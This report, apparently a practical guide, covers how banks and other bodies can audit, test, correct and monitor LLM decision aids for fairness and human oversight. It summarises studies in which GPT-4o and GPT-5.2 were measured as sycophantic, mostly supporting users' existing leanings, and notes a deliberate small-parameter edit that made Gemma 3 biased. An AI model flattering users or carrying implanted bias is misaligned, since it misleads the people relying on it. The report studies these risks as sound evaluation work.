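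|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company reviews itself | The AI system's own account |
| 1 | Another team under the same management does the review | Logs that the supplier controls |
| 2 | The company pays a separate firm | Logs whose hashes an outside witness holds |
| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access | Records made in secure hardware that the supplier cannot falsify |

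The remaining scale covers technology that the auditor and the audited system share. If both rely on the same LLM, they may have the same blind spots. When the errors of n auditors have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. With ρ = 0.5, ten auditors count as 1.8, and no number of them can count as more than two.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An outside firm with full white-box access would still get a grade of no more than 1 if it relied on logs that the supplier could have altered. A bank should look at all three grades, because the lowest does not show how many weaknesses there are. It should also ignore the estimate that a typical internal audit of an agent finds 5.9% of detectable faults, because that figure comes from assumed values rather than measurements.

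An auditor's independence depends on whose conduct is under review. If a bank pays an auditor to test a supplier's model, and the contract guarantees access, the audit can reach grade 3 for control. If the same auditor then assesses the bank's own lending, the grade falls to 2 because the bank is paying for a report on itself.

The outside audits that US AI companies promised in 2026 would also reach only grade 2 for control. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX committed to them in a voluntary accord with the White House. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, no date is set for the auditors to finish.

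The accord is also about different risks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A bank reading a favourable report on these risks would learn almost nothing about whether the model treats mortgage applicants equally.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor warns that without rules, careless firms can undercut careful ones. Both writers would gain from stricter rules because their firms sell audits, but the gaps are real.

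Other ways of appointing auditors have problems too. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models, after a proposal based on the US financial industry's self-regulator. Such a body could stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor, but the industry might still influence its standards. Government testers may face political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some critics of non-profit evaluators object to their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement.

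No matter who appoints the auditor, a bank can ask the questions Desai suggests for any audit report: who did the work, what expertise they had, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. It should also ask whether the auditor helped design the controls it assessed, and whether it was free to publish unfavourable findings.

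## Testing the reviewer and the model together

An audit trail can show that an underwriter approved a model's recommendation, but not whether the underwriter would have noticed a mistake in it. Many rules depend on reviewers noticing such mistakes. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

Human review may be an unreliable safeguard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions about defendants. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score decided no more accurately than those who did not, and in some conditions the score widened the racial gap in their decisions. An assessor therefore has to test the model and its reviewers together.

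### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Reviewers can accept wrong advice too readily (automation bias) or reject sound advice (*algorithm aversion*). An assessor can't detect either from how often reviewers agree with the model, because agreeing 90% of the time is fine if the model is right in those cases. The assessor needs cases with known answers, and some reviewers who work on them without the model's advice.

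*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run in mid-2025 with 125 caseworkers who help people in Los Angeles apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100% by choosing which suggestions would be wrong.

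The table gives the share of right answers on the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

These figures imply that a chatbot has to be much more accurate to help with easy questions than with hard ones. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised users' accuracy by 10.4 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 45.3. The chatbot therefore helps only if it is right more than 45.3 / (10.4 + 45.3), or 81%, of the time. On hard questions, the same calculation gives 17%. The 81% figure is rough because it is based on four questions, but an agency could still make its staff less accurate by giving them a chatbot for questions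 they already answer well.

The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Those who saw only correct suggestions got 65% of the hard questions right. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), so they could not adjust their trust accordingly. The suggestions did not save time either. Caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without. However, Gosciak and colleagues had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. People who could check the rules might catch more errors.

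### When the advice is biased

The closest experiment to a loan officer's work used a conventional statistical model instead of an LLM. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair for a loan or a job. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a model that favoured men and Germans, and a third had advice from one that ignored sex and nationality.

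The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) found that professionals followed a biased model and a fairer one equally, although the researchers had told them which one could lead them to discriminate. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the biased model they favoured men, and with the fairer model the difference between the sexes disappeared. A preference for German applicants remained even with the fairer model. The study concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

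The professionals often overrode the models. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A bank therefore can't take frequent overrides as a sign that its underwriters are correcting a bias. It has to compare their final decisions across groups. It should also look at what it rewards underwriters for, because most participants would have earned more by following either model, and in interviews they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

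### When the advice agrees with the user

Sycophancy could further weaken oversight if a model persuades reviewers that their first impression was right. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this on 1,510 American adults in March 2026. Each participant faced ten of 30 decision problems, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger or how to work out a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes before deciding. The study produced about 10,000 conversations.

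The models were sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations they raised supported the participant's leaning. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% predicted that such conversations would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to a model narrowed the gap between the average choices of people who leaned towards a higher number, such as a larger gift, and those of people who leaned towards a lower one. Without a conversation, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to a model lowered the first group's choices by 0.113 and raised the second group's by 0.103, so the gap shrank by about 0.22. On problems with a correct answer, people also made slightly smaller errors.

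The likely reason is that the models still raised points people had overlooked, since 38% of the considerations went against the person's leaning. When the researchers instructed the models to be more sycophantic, that share fell to 23% and the gap was no longer significantly smaller than without a conversation. Sycophancy removed a benefit of the advice but did not make choices more extreme than having no advice did. A reviewer's confidence is also weak evidence that the review was good, because the more sycophantic models raised people's certainty more than the ordinary ones did and reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant.

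These results may not apply in a minister's office. The participants had a short description of the whole problem, whereas an official who reads a brief on rent caps may depend on the model for the facts. A ministry could use the same design by asking officials which option they favour, giving some of them the brief, and comparing their final choices.

### Trials in courts and benefit offices

Court staff in Los Angeles check whether debt collectors have met the legal requirements before the court rules against people who never responded to the lawsuit. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, gave this task to 66 law students. Some worked alone, and others had an assistant built on GPT-4.1 that recommended a decision on each requirement and quoted supporting passages from the case file. Average accuracy was 88% without the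 assistant and 94% with it, and the assisted students were 26% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that the unaided students avoided.

Accuracy is a poor summary of this kind of review, because most files meet most requirements. In 11 of the reviews, the file had a defect serious enough to block a judgment. The unaided students rejected the file in eight of these reviews (73%), and the assisted students in nine (82%). The assisted students also accepted more of the files without such a defect (91% versus 82%). Much of the measured improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms, and 11 reviews are too few to show whether the assistant helps people catch serious defects.

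*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in Colorado of a model, a version of Llama 3 8B, that drafts follow-up questions about unemployment claims. Eight officials wrote 788 drafts for 200 past claims, alternating between weeks with and without the model. All eight found it useful. But colleagues who compared the drafts without knowing which were written with the model saw no significant difference in quality, and the average time saved was only four seconds.

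The trial also shows why people working without the model have to take part in the same test. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited draft questions to those the agency had originally sent, by 54% to 31%, but they also preferred the questions that officials wrote unaided during the trial, by 56% to 26%. The first comparison alone could therefore have overstated the model's benefit. The officials in the trial may have been unusually skilled, had more time or taken more care because they were in a trial.

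The largest experiment involved 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, gave some of them JudgeGPT, an assistant based on GPT-4. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that the tool and suitable training raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3%, with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments. The training consisted of six 90-minute lectures, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. This is good evidence that judges can work faster with such a tool, but the number of cases resolved does not measure how many of the tool's errors the judges caught.

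### Tools that help a reviewer check

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-text explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations. Evidence that people could verify reduced the problem, which is why the team's assistant quotes the file.

Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, apply the idea to depositions, which are transcripts of sworn pre-trial testimony that often run to hundreds of pages. In their prototype, an LLM lists the facts in the transcript, with the page and line of each. It then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary, so the lawyer can see what the summary leaves out. It also checks whether each citation supports the sentence it accompanies. In one example, the summary valued a "life insurance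 policy" at $10 million, but the cited passage gave the amount without mentioning life insurance. The prototype marked the citation as insufficient and left the correction to the lawyer.

Farzi and colleagues describe the tool but do not test whether lawyers catch more errors with it. An LLM also writes the list of facts, so the list may omit the same fact as the summary. A law firm should therefore test the tool with planted omissions before relying on it.

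Another approach is to show people the evidence for and against the options and let them judge, instead of defending one answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this "evaluative" help with people reporting illegal online content, who had to choose the legal provision that applied. When the AI was wrong, they chose correctly 28 percentage points more often with evaluative help than with a conventional explanation.

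*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a warning about bias on non-experts who made parole decisions. Their decisions became fairer. But the researchers generated the bias levels artificially, and a bank would seldom know how biased a particular recommendation was.

### Planting errors in ordinary work

A law firm can measure its own reviewers by planting errors in the model's memos:

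1. Experts prepare a set of cases and agree on the right answers. In some of the model's memos they plant one error each, such as an invented case or an omitted exception.
2. The firm mixes these memos into ordinary work, under the usual deadlines and with about the usual share of faults. Reviewers know that tests take place, but not which memos belong to them.
3. Lawyers handle the cases in three ways: alone, with the model, and with the model plus a checking aid. Each lawyer works in all three ways but never sees the same case twice.
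4. Experts who don't know how a memo came about count the faults left in the finished version. The firm also records the total time, the planted errors caught and the sound memos that reviewers wrongly sent back.
5. Someone removes any remaining planted errors before a memo leaves the office.

Realistic conditions matter in the second step. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that the design of an experiment can change how strongly judges respond to a prediction. The test should also run for months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a study of judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits.

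The number of planted errors limits what the firm can learn. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, the catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. For an 80% chance of telling a catch rate p₁ from another rate p₂, each way of working needs roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

planted errors. To tell 70% from 80%, that is about 290. A smaller firm may have to combine its results with those of others, or settle for detecting only large differences.

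### How many faulty memos get through

In this invented example, a model writes 1,000 memos, 20% of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 70% of the faulty ones. The number that pass is

1,000 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.70) = 60.

If the reviewers also approve all 800 sound memos, 60 of the 860 approved memos, or 7%, are faulty.

The average catch rate can hide the most harmful errors. Suppose 120 of the 200 faulty memos cite an invented case and the other 80 omit an exception to a deadline. If reviewers catch 114 of the first kind and 26 of the second, they catch 70% overall, but 54 of the 60 memos that pass have the wrong deadline.

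Time pressure can greatly change the result. In the Los Angeles experiment, the average times imply that unaided students spent about 5.8 minutes on a file's seven requirements and assisted students about 4.3. The students had up to ten minutes per file, while the court's staff spend about four on average. Worledge and colleagues did not test a four-minute limit, so nobody knows how many errors the students would have caught under it. The next table continues the invented example, with assumed catch rates for a shorter review.

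| Review of each memo | Faulty memos caught | Faulty memos passed | Faulty share of approved memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 70% | 60 | 7.0% |
| 5 minutes | 40% | 120 | 13.0% |
| 5 minutes with a checking aid | 60% | 80 | 9.1% |

Suppose lawyers working without the model leave faults in 90 of 1,000 finished memos. The model then improves the firm's work if reviewers have 15 minutes, and makes it worse if they have five minutes and no checking aid. A firm that tested its reviewers at 15 minutes and later cut the time to five would be relying on a result that no longer applied.

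A better model may not improve the finished work either. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes research on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had higher-quality AI. If a new version of the model cuts the number of faulty memos from 200 to 100, but reviewers come to trust it and catch only 40% of them, 60 faulty memos still pass.

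## Correcting faults, deciding on use and monitoring

A bank whose mortgage model fails a test can sometimes keep using it. The bank can instruct the model to be fair, withhold details about the applicant from it, edit its internal computations, send doubtful applications to a person, or use fixed rules to make the decision. Any of these can reduce one fault but leave or create another.

### Telling the model to be fair

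The easiest correction is for the bank to add a one-sentence instruction to the prompt, but the model still has the information about race or sex and can still use it. In the mortgage test by Bowen and colleagues, one such instruction closed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap but not its gap in interest rates.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias instructions still work in realistic prompts. They gave models real résumés under names that signalled race and sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Their four instructions ranged from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. They then kept the same instructions but added an employer's name, location and description of its culture.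 Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps that appeared favoured Black candidates and women.

The gaps were hard to predict. They disappeared when the three commercial models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing Meta's praise of diversity from the description made little difference, although it had seemed a likely cause. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Still, the bank should include its lending policy in the prompt it tests.

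### Removing identifying details

Deleting an applicant's name keeps it from affecting the answer, but other clues to race, such as a college, may remain. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges' prestige and region could also have contributed to the gap, but it shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal signal for race, so race probably explains much of it.

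Writing style can reveal a customer's education and social class, and a bank could hide these clues by having an LLM rewrite every letter in the same plain style. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested whether writing style affected AI decisions on American consumers' complaints about financial firms. LLMs were told to keep the facts while rewriting each complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Three AI systems then decided whether the consumer should receive money, some other remedy or nothing. In the final test, no gap between groups in awards of money exceeded 0.5 percentage points, but two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

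Priest then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 18,000 of these versions in one plain, polite style. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's gaps by 94% for education and 87% for social class, and the model remained about as responsive to relevant facts. With Jev, which gives probabilities instead of text, the same correction reversed two of the gaps. Neither system became more consistent in its decisions about individual complaints.

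Rewriting can also change the facts. Two other LLMs checked a sample of the study's rewrites; one flagged 3.3% as containing a change that could affect the remedy, and the other flagged 11.7%. A bank that rewrites letters therefore has to keep the originals and compare the rewrites with them. It also has to store the deleted names separately, or it won't be able to check later whether its decisions differ between groups.

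### Editing the model's activations

Activation steering, which researchers use to look for hidden bias, can also help to remove it. Karvonen and Marks did this in four steps:

1. Run the model on short texts that signal different races, and average its activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to get a direction, u, that separates the groups.
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
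4. While the model works, move every activation, v, to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose texts with Black names average 3 along this direction and those with White names average 1, so b is 2. An application at 3.4 and another at 0.7 both move to 2, so the model can no longer tell them apart along this direction. The researchers did the same for sex, in every layer and for every token.

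In four downloadable models, this reduced every gap to less than 2.5 percentage points, and most to less than 1. It also worked when the only sign of race was the applicant's college. The directions came from invented scenarios, so it is encouraging that the correction also worked on real résumés. On a general knowledge test, Mistral Small 24B's score fell by 0.1 points and Gemma 3 12B's by 3.7. A cruder method, which moved the activations to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

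This is the most convincing evidence that any of the corrections works with realistic prompts, but it comes from one study of hiring that compared only Black with White candidates and women with men. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work that roughly halved racial bias, but the reduction carried over poorly to new prompts. *DSO* (2025) found that existing steering methods struggle to produce equal outcomes across groups. The method also requires white-box access, so a bank that uses a supplier's service cannot apply it.

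### Referring doubtful files to a person

A bank can also withhold the model's recommendation when it is uncertain. For example, the bank could submit each file to the model ten times and send it to an underwriter unless at least nine answers agree. This catches files whose result depends on chance, but not consistent mistakes, such as always counting a one-off bonus as regular pay.

Referral can also create a new inequality. Suppose the model refers 10% of files from a majority group and 25% from a minority group, and each referral takes two weeks. Even if the underwriters decide every case correctly, minority applicants are more likely to lose a house because of the delay. Priest cites earlier research in which declining to decide uncertain cases widened gaps between groups, but found no such effect in the complaints. The bank therefore has to compare referral rates and waiting times between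 groups, as well as final decisions.

### Letting fixed rules decide

Another option is to extract facts from the documents with the LLM and make the decision with a scorecard. Tavasoli, Sharbaf and Madani (2025), in *Responsible Innovation*, recommend this for decisions where a financial firm must show that it followed the rules. They argue that fixed rules are more consistent and easier to audit, but they do not measure how well the combination works.

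Even with a scorecard, a wrong fact can produce a wrong decision. Suppose the rule refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. An applicant who earns 4,000 a month, including 400 from a second job, and pays 1,500 towards debts is at 37.5% and should pass. If the model leaves out the second job, the figure rises to 41.7% and the bank refuses the loan. The rule may also have an unequal effect, and the scorecard may have no place for a good explanation, such as an illness that led to a missed payment.

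This approach is probably the best place to start for mortgages, because a person can check each extracted figure against a bank statement. The bank should compare error rates between groups and look especially closely at files near the cut-off. The approach is less useful for a legal memo or a policy brief, where no scorecard can take over the judgement.

### Retesting after every correction

Priest's results show why a bank cannot assume that a correction that worked on one model will work on another. Even a small change to a single model can matter. Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma 3 12B, which has about 12 billion parameters, consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer. They did this deliberately, but a bank that retrains a model for another purpose could also change the model's decisions unintentionally.

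The retest has to cover accuracy, stated reasons and human review as well as the fault the bank corrected. A model that referred every application to an underwriter would have no gap between groups but would be useless. Priest checked whether a system still responded to relevant facts by adding a documented bank error to some complaints and recasting others as the customer's own mistake. A lender can run the same check by changing an applicant's income or debts.

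The bank also needs new files for the final test. Suppose it tries 20 instructions, none of which has any effect, on a model with a true gap of 1 percentage point. If each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.5 points, the smallest of the 20 measured gaps will average only about 0.07 points. The bank would choose the instruction with the smallest gap and believe it had solved the problem. A test on new files would probably show a gap of about 1 point.

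Full retests are expensive, but stopping some tests early can reduce the expense. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes a search for unstated factors in which software stops testing a feature once the result is clear or a significant result has become very unlikely. This cuts the number of requests by about a third.

### What the four-fifths rule lets through

A test needs a threshold for failure. Many fairness tools use the four-fifths rule, which comes from US guidelines on hiring. Under it, regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest rate for any group.

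Suppose a bank approves 27.3% of applicants from one group and 22.0% from another. The ratio is 22.0 / 27.3 = 0.81, so the bank passes. But the gap of 5.3 percentage points means 5,300 fewer approvals for every 100,000 applicants in the second group.

When approval rates are high, the rule allows even larger gaps. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) reports that lenders in New York State refused 9.5% of White applicants and 17.0% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages in 2022. If they approved everyone else, the ratio of approval rates was 83.0 / 90.5 = 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, although lenders refused Black applicants 1.8 times as often. The approval rate for Black applicants could have fallen to 72.4% and the lenders would still have passed. Differences in debts and deposits may explain part of this gap, but the four-fifths rule cannot show how much.

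The rule also doesn't account for chance. A fair model that approves half of all applicants will fail about one test in four if the bank tests it on 50 people from each of two groups. *AgentFairBench* (2026) found a ratio of 0.774 in one of 34 comparisons and warned that the rule is easily triggered in small samples.

Combining results can hide bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports an adverse impact ratio of 0.821 for Black applicants across 11 positions in one group of occupations. That is above the usual threshold of 0.8, but three of the positions showed adverse impact when checked individually. A bank should therefore check each loan product separately.

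*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) points out that only employment regulators use the rule, as a quick screen outside court. Judges give more weight to statistical significance and consider whether the employer had a good reason for the practice. The rule is even less suitable for matched pairs, where a gap of 5.3 points would be strong evidence of unequal treatment, whatever the ratio.

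### Setting limits before the test

For each test, the bank should write down the measure, the groups, the largest acceptable error or gap, and what will happen if the model fails. As in equivalence testing, the whole confidence interval must fall within the limit. Suppose the bank requires the model to misread incomes in fewer than 2% of files. If the model misreads 12 of 1,000, the observed rate is 1.2% and the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1.9%, so the model passes. With 15 errors, the upper bound would be 2.3%, so the model would fail.

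Priest set benchmarks for the gaps in the complaints study only after seeing the main results, and so uses them to describe how large the gaps are, not to test them. A bank should not average its results across tests, because misreading fewer incomes does not make up for refusing an applicant a mortgage on the basis of race.

### What existing protocols make someone measure

Official and academic protocols can help a bank or ministry choose what to test, but they leave most of the limits to the user.

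*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* is a short guide for policymakers. The principles are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Officials should check a model's information against original sources, name a person who answers for each decision, and disclose how they used the model, in more detail if it contributed to the substance than if it only improved the wording. They should also remain able to do the work without it. The guide does not specify how many claims to check or how many errors are too many. A ministry could test whether staff can still work without the model by having them write a few briefs each quarter without it and asking experts to grade them.

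The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for all kinds of AI in 2023. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Organisations that use the framework should evaluate bias and record the results, but each decides how much risk to accept.

In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, and two other federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the new guidance does not cover generative AI, which includes LLMs, and is not enforceable. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks still have to manage the risks of LLMs under their general duties.

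In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for "super intelligence", the current US administration's term for AI. The framework classifies uses by their possible consequences rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may therefore pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with the framework. But banks can use it to anticipate examiners' questions. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have a similar guide.

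Canada's impact questionnaire gives each project a score, which falls by 15% if the planned safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points. The score describes the project rather than the model's performance, so two projects using models with very different error rates could receive the same score.

| Protocol | What users measure or record | A duty without a fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT principles | The responsible person and how officials used the model | Represent all relevant groups fairly |
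| NIST framework | Risks, chosen measures and results | Keep risk at an acceptable level |
| OCC framework for examiners | Purpose, permitted use, owner and possible consequences | Monitor against thresholds that the bank chooses |
| Canada's impact assessment | A score for the project's impact | Check the data for unintended bias |

Leaving the limits open is partly reasonable, because an error rate that is acceptable for a search tool may be far too high for a mortgage model. But a bank could then complete all the paperwork without showing that its model treats applicants equally.

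### Monitoring after launch

Resubmitting the same files each week can reveal changes in the model but not in the applicants, so the bank also has to track approvals, referrals and waiting times for each group. If it tests one measure every month at the usual 5% threshold, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even when the model is fair. Setting the alarm at three standard errors reduces this to about 3%.

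Suppose the approval gap between two groups is normally 3 percentage points, with a monthly standard error of 0.8. The alarm then sounds at 5.4 points. A lasting rise to 4.5 points could go unnoticed for months, so the bank should also check the six-month average, which would trigger the alarm at about 4 points.

Averages can miss rare but serious errors. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists such events among the things a bank may monitor. Complaints can reveal some of them, but only if applicants know that a model was involved, so the bank should tell them in its letters.

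### A decision record for the mortgage model

The record should fit on one page so that the people who approve the model read it. In this invented example, the bank requires 90% intervals for gaps and 95% one-sided bounds for the other measures.

| Test | Limit set in advance | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gap in 5,200 matched pairs | Within 0.5 points either way | 0.1 (−0.2 to 0.4) | Pass |
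| Approval gap among 20,000 past applicants | At most 0.5 points wider than under the present procedure | 0.2 narrower (0.6 narrower to 0.2 wider) | Pass |
| Misread income, all applicants | Below 2% | 12 of 1,000 (upper bound 1.9%) | Pass |
| Misread income, applicants with several employers | Below 4% | 11 of 300 (upper bound about 6%) | Not shown |
| Refusals that change when the bank improves every stated reason | At least 90% | 124 of 200 (62%) | Fail |
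| Planted errors that underwriters catch | At least 70% | 229 of 290 (lower bound 75%) | Pass |

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| System | Exact model version, prompt and settings used in the tests |
| Permitted use | Recommend approval for applicants with one employer; an underwriter makes the final decision |
| Forbidden use | Recommending refusals, writing reasons for applicants, or assessing other kinds of loan |
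| Owner | The head of mortgage underwriting, by name, with power to suspend the model |
| Triggers for retesting | A change to the model, prompt, documents or review time; a new kind of applicant; an alarm; otherwise every six months |
| Complaints | An underwriter new to the case reviews the original documents, can change the decision, and replies within ten working days |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A retest shows a matched-pair gap above 0.5 points; the supplier withdraws the tested version; or records are too incomplete to investigate complaints |

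The tests a model fails determine what it may be used for. The model misread income for 3.7% of applicants with several employers, which is below the limit, but 300 files were too few to show that the true rate is also below it. These applications go straight to an underwriter until the bank has tested more files. The bank has to check that these applicants do not wait much longer than others.

The stated reasons failed clearly, so software turns every recommended refusal into a referral, and the underwriter decides without seeing the model's answer. This doesn't affect the model's approvals, but it changes the underwriters' mix of work, so the bank has to repeat the test with planted errors before launch.

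If the bank later withdraws the model, underwriters need enough time and practice to take over its work. The bank should also reopen the applications it has turned down since the model last passed its tests, because some of those applicants may still be entitled to a loan.
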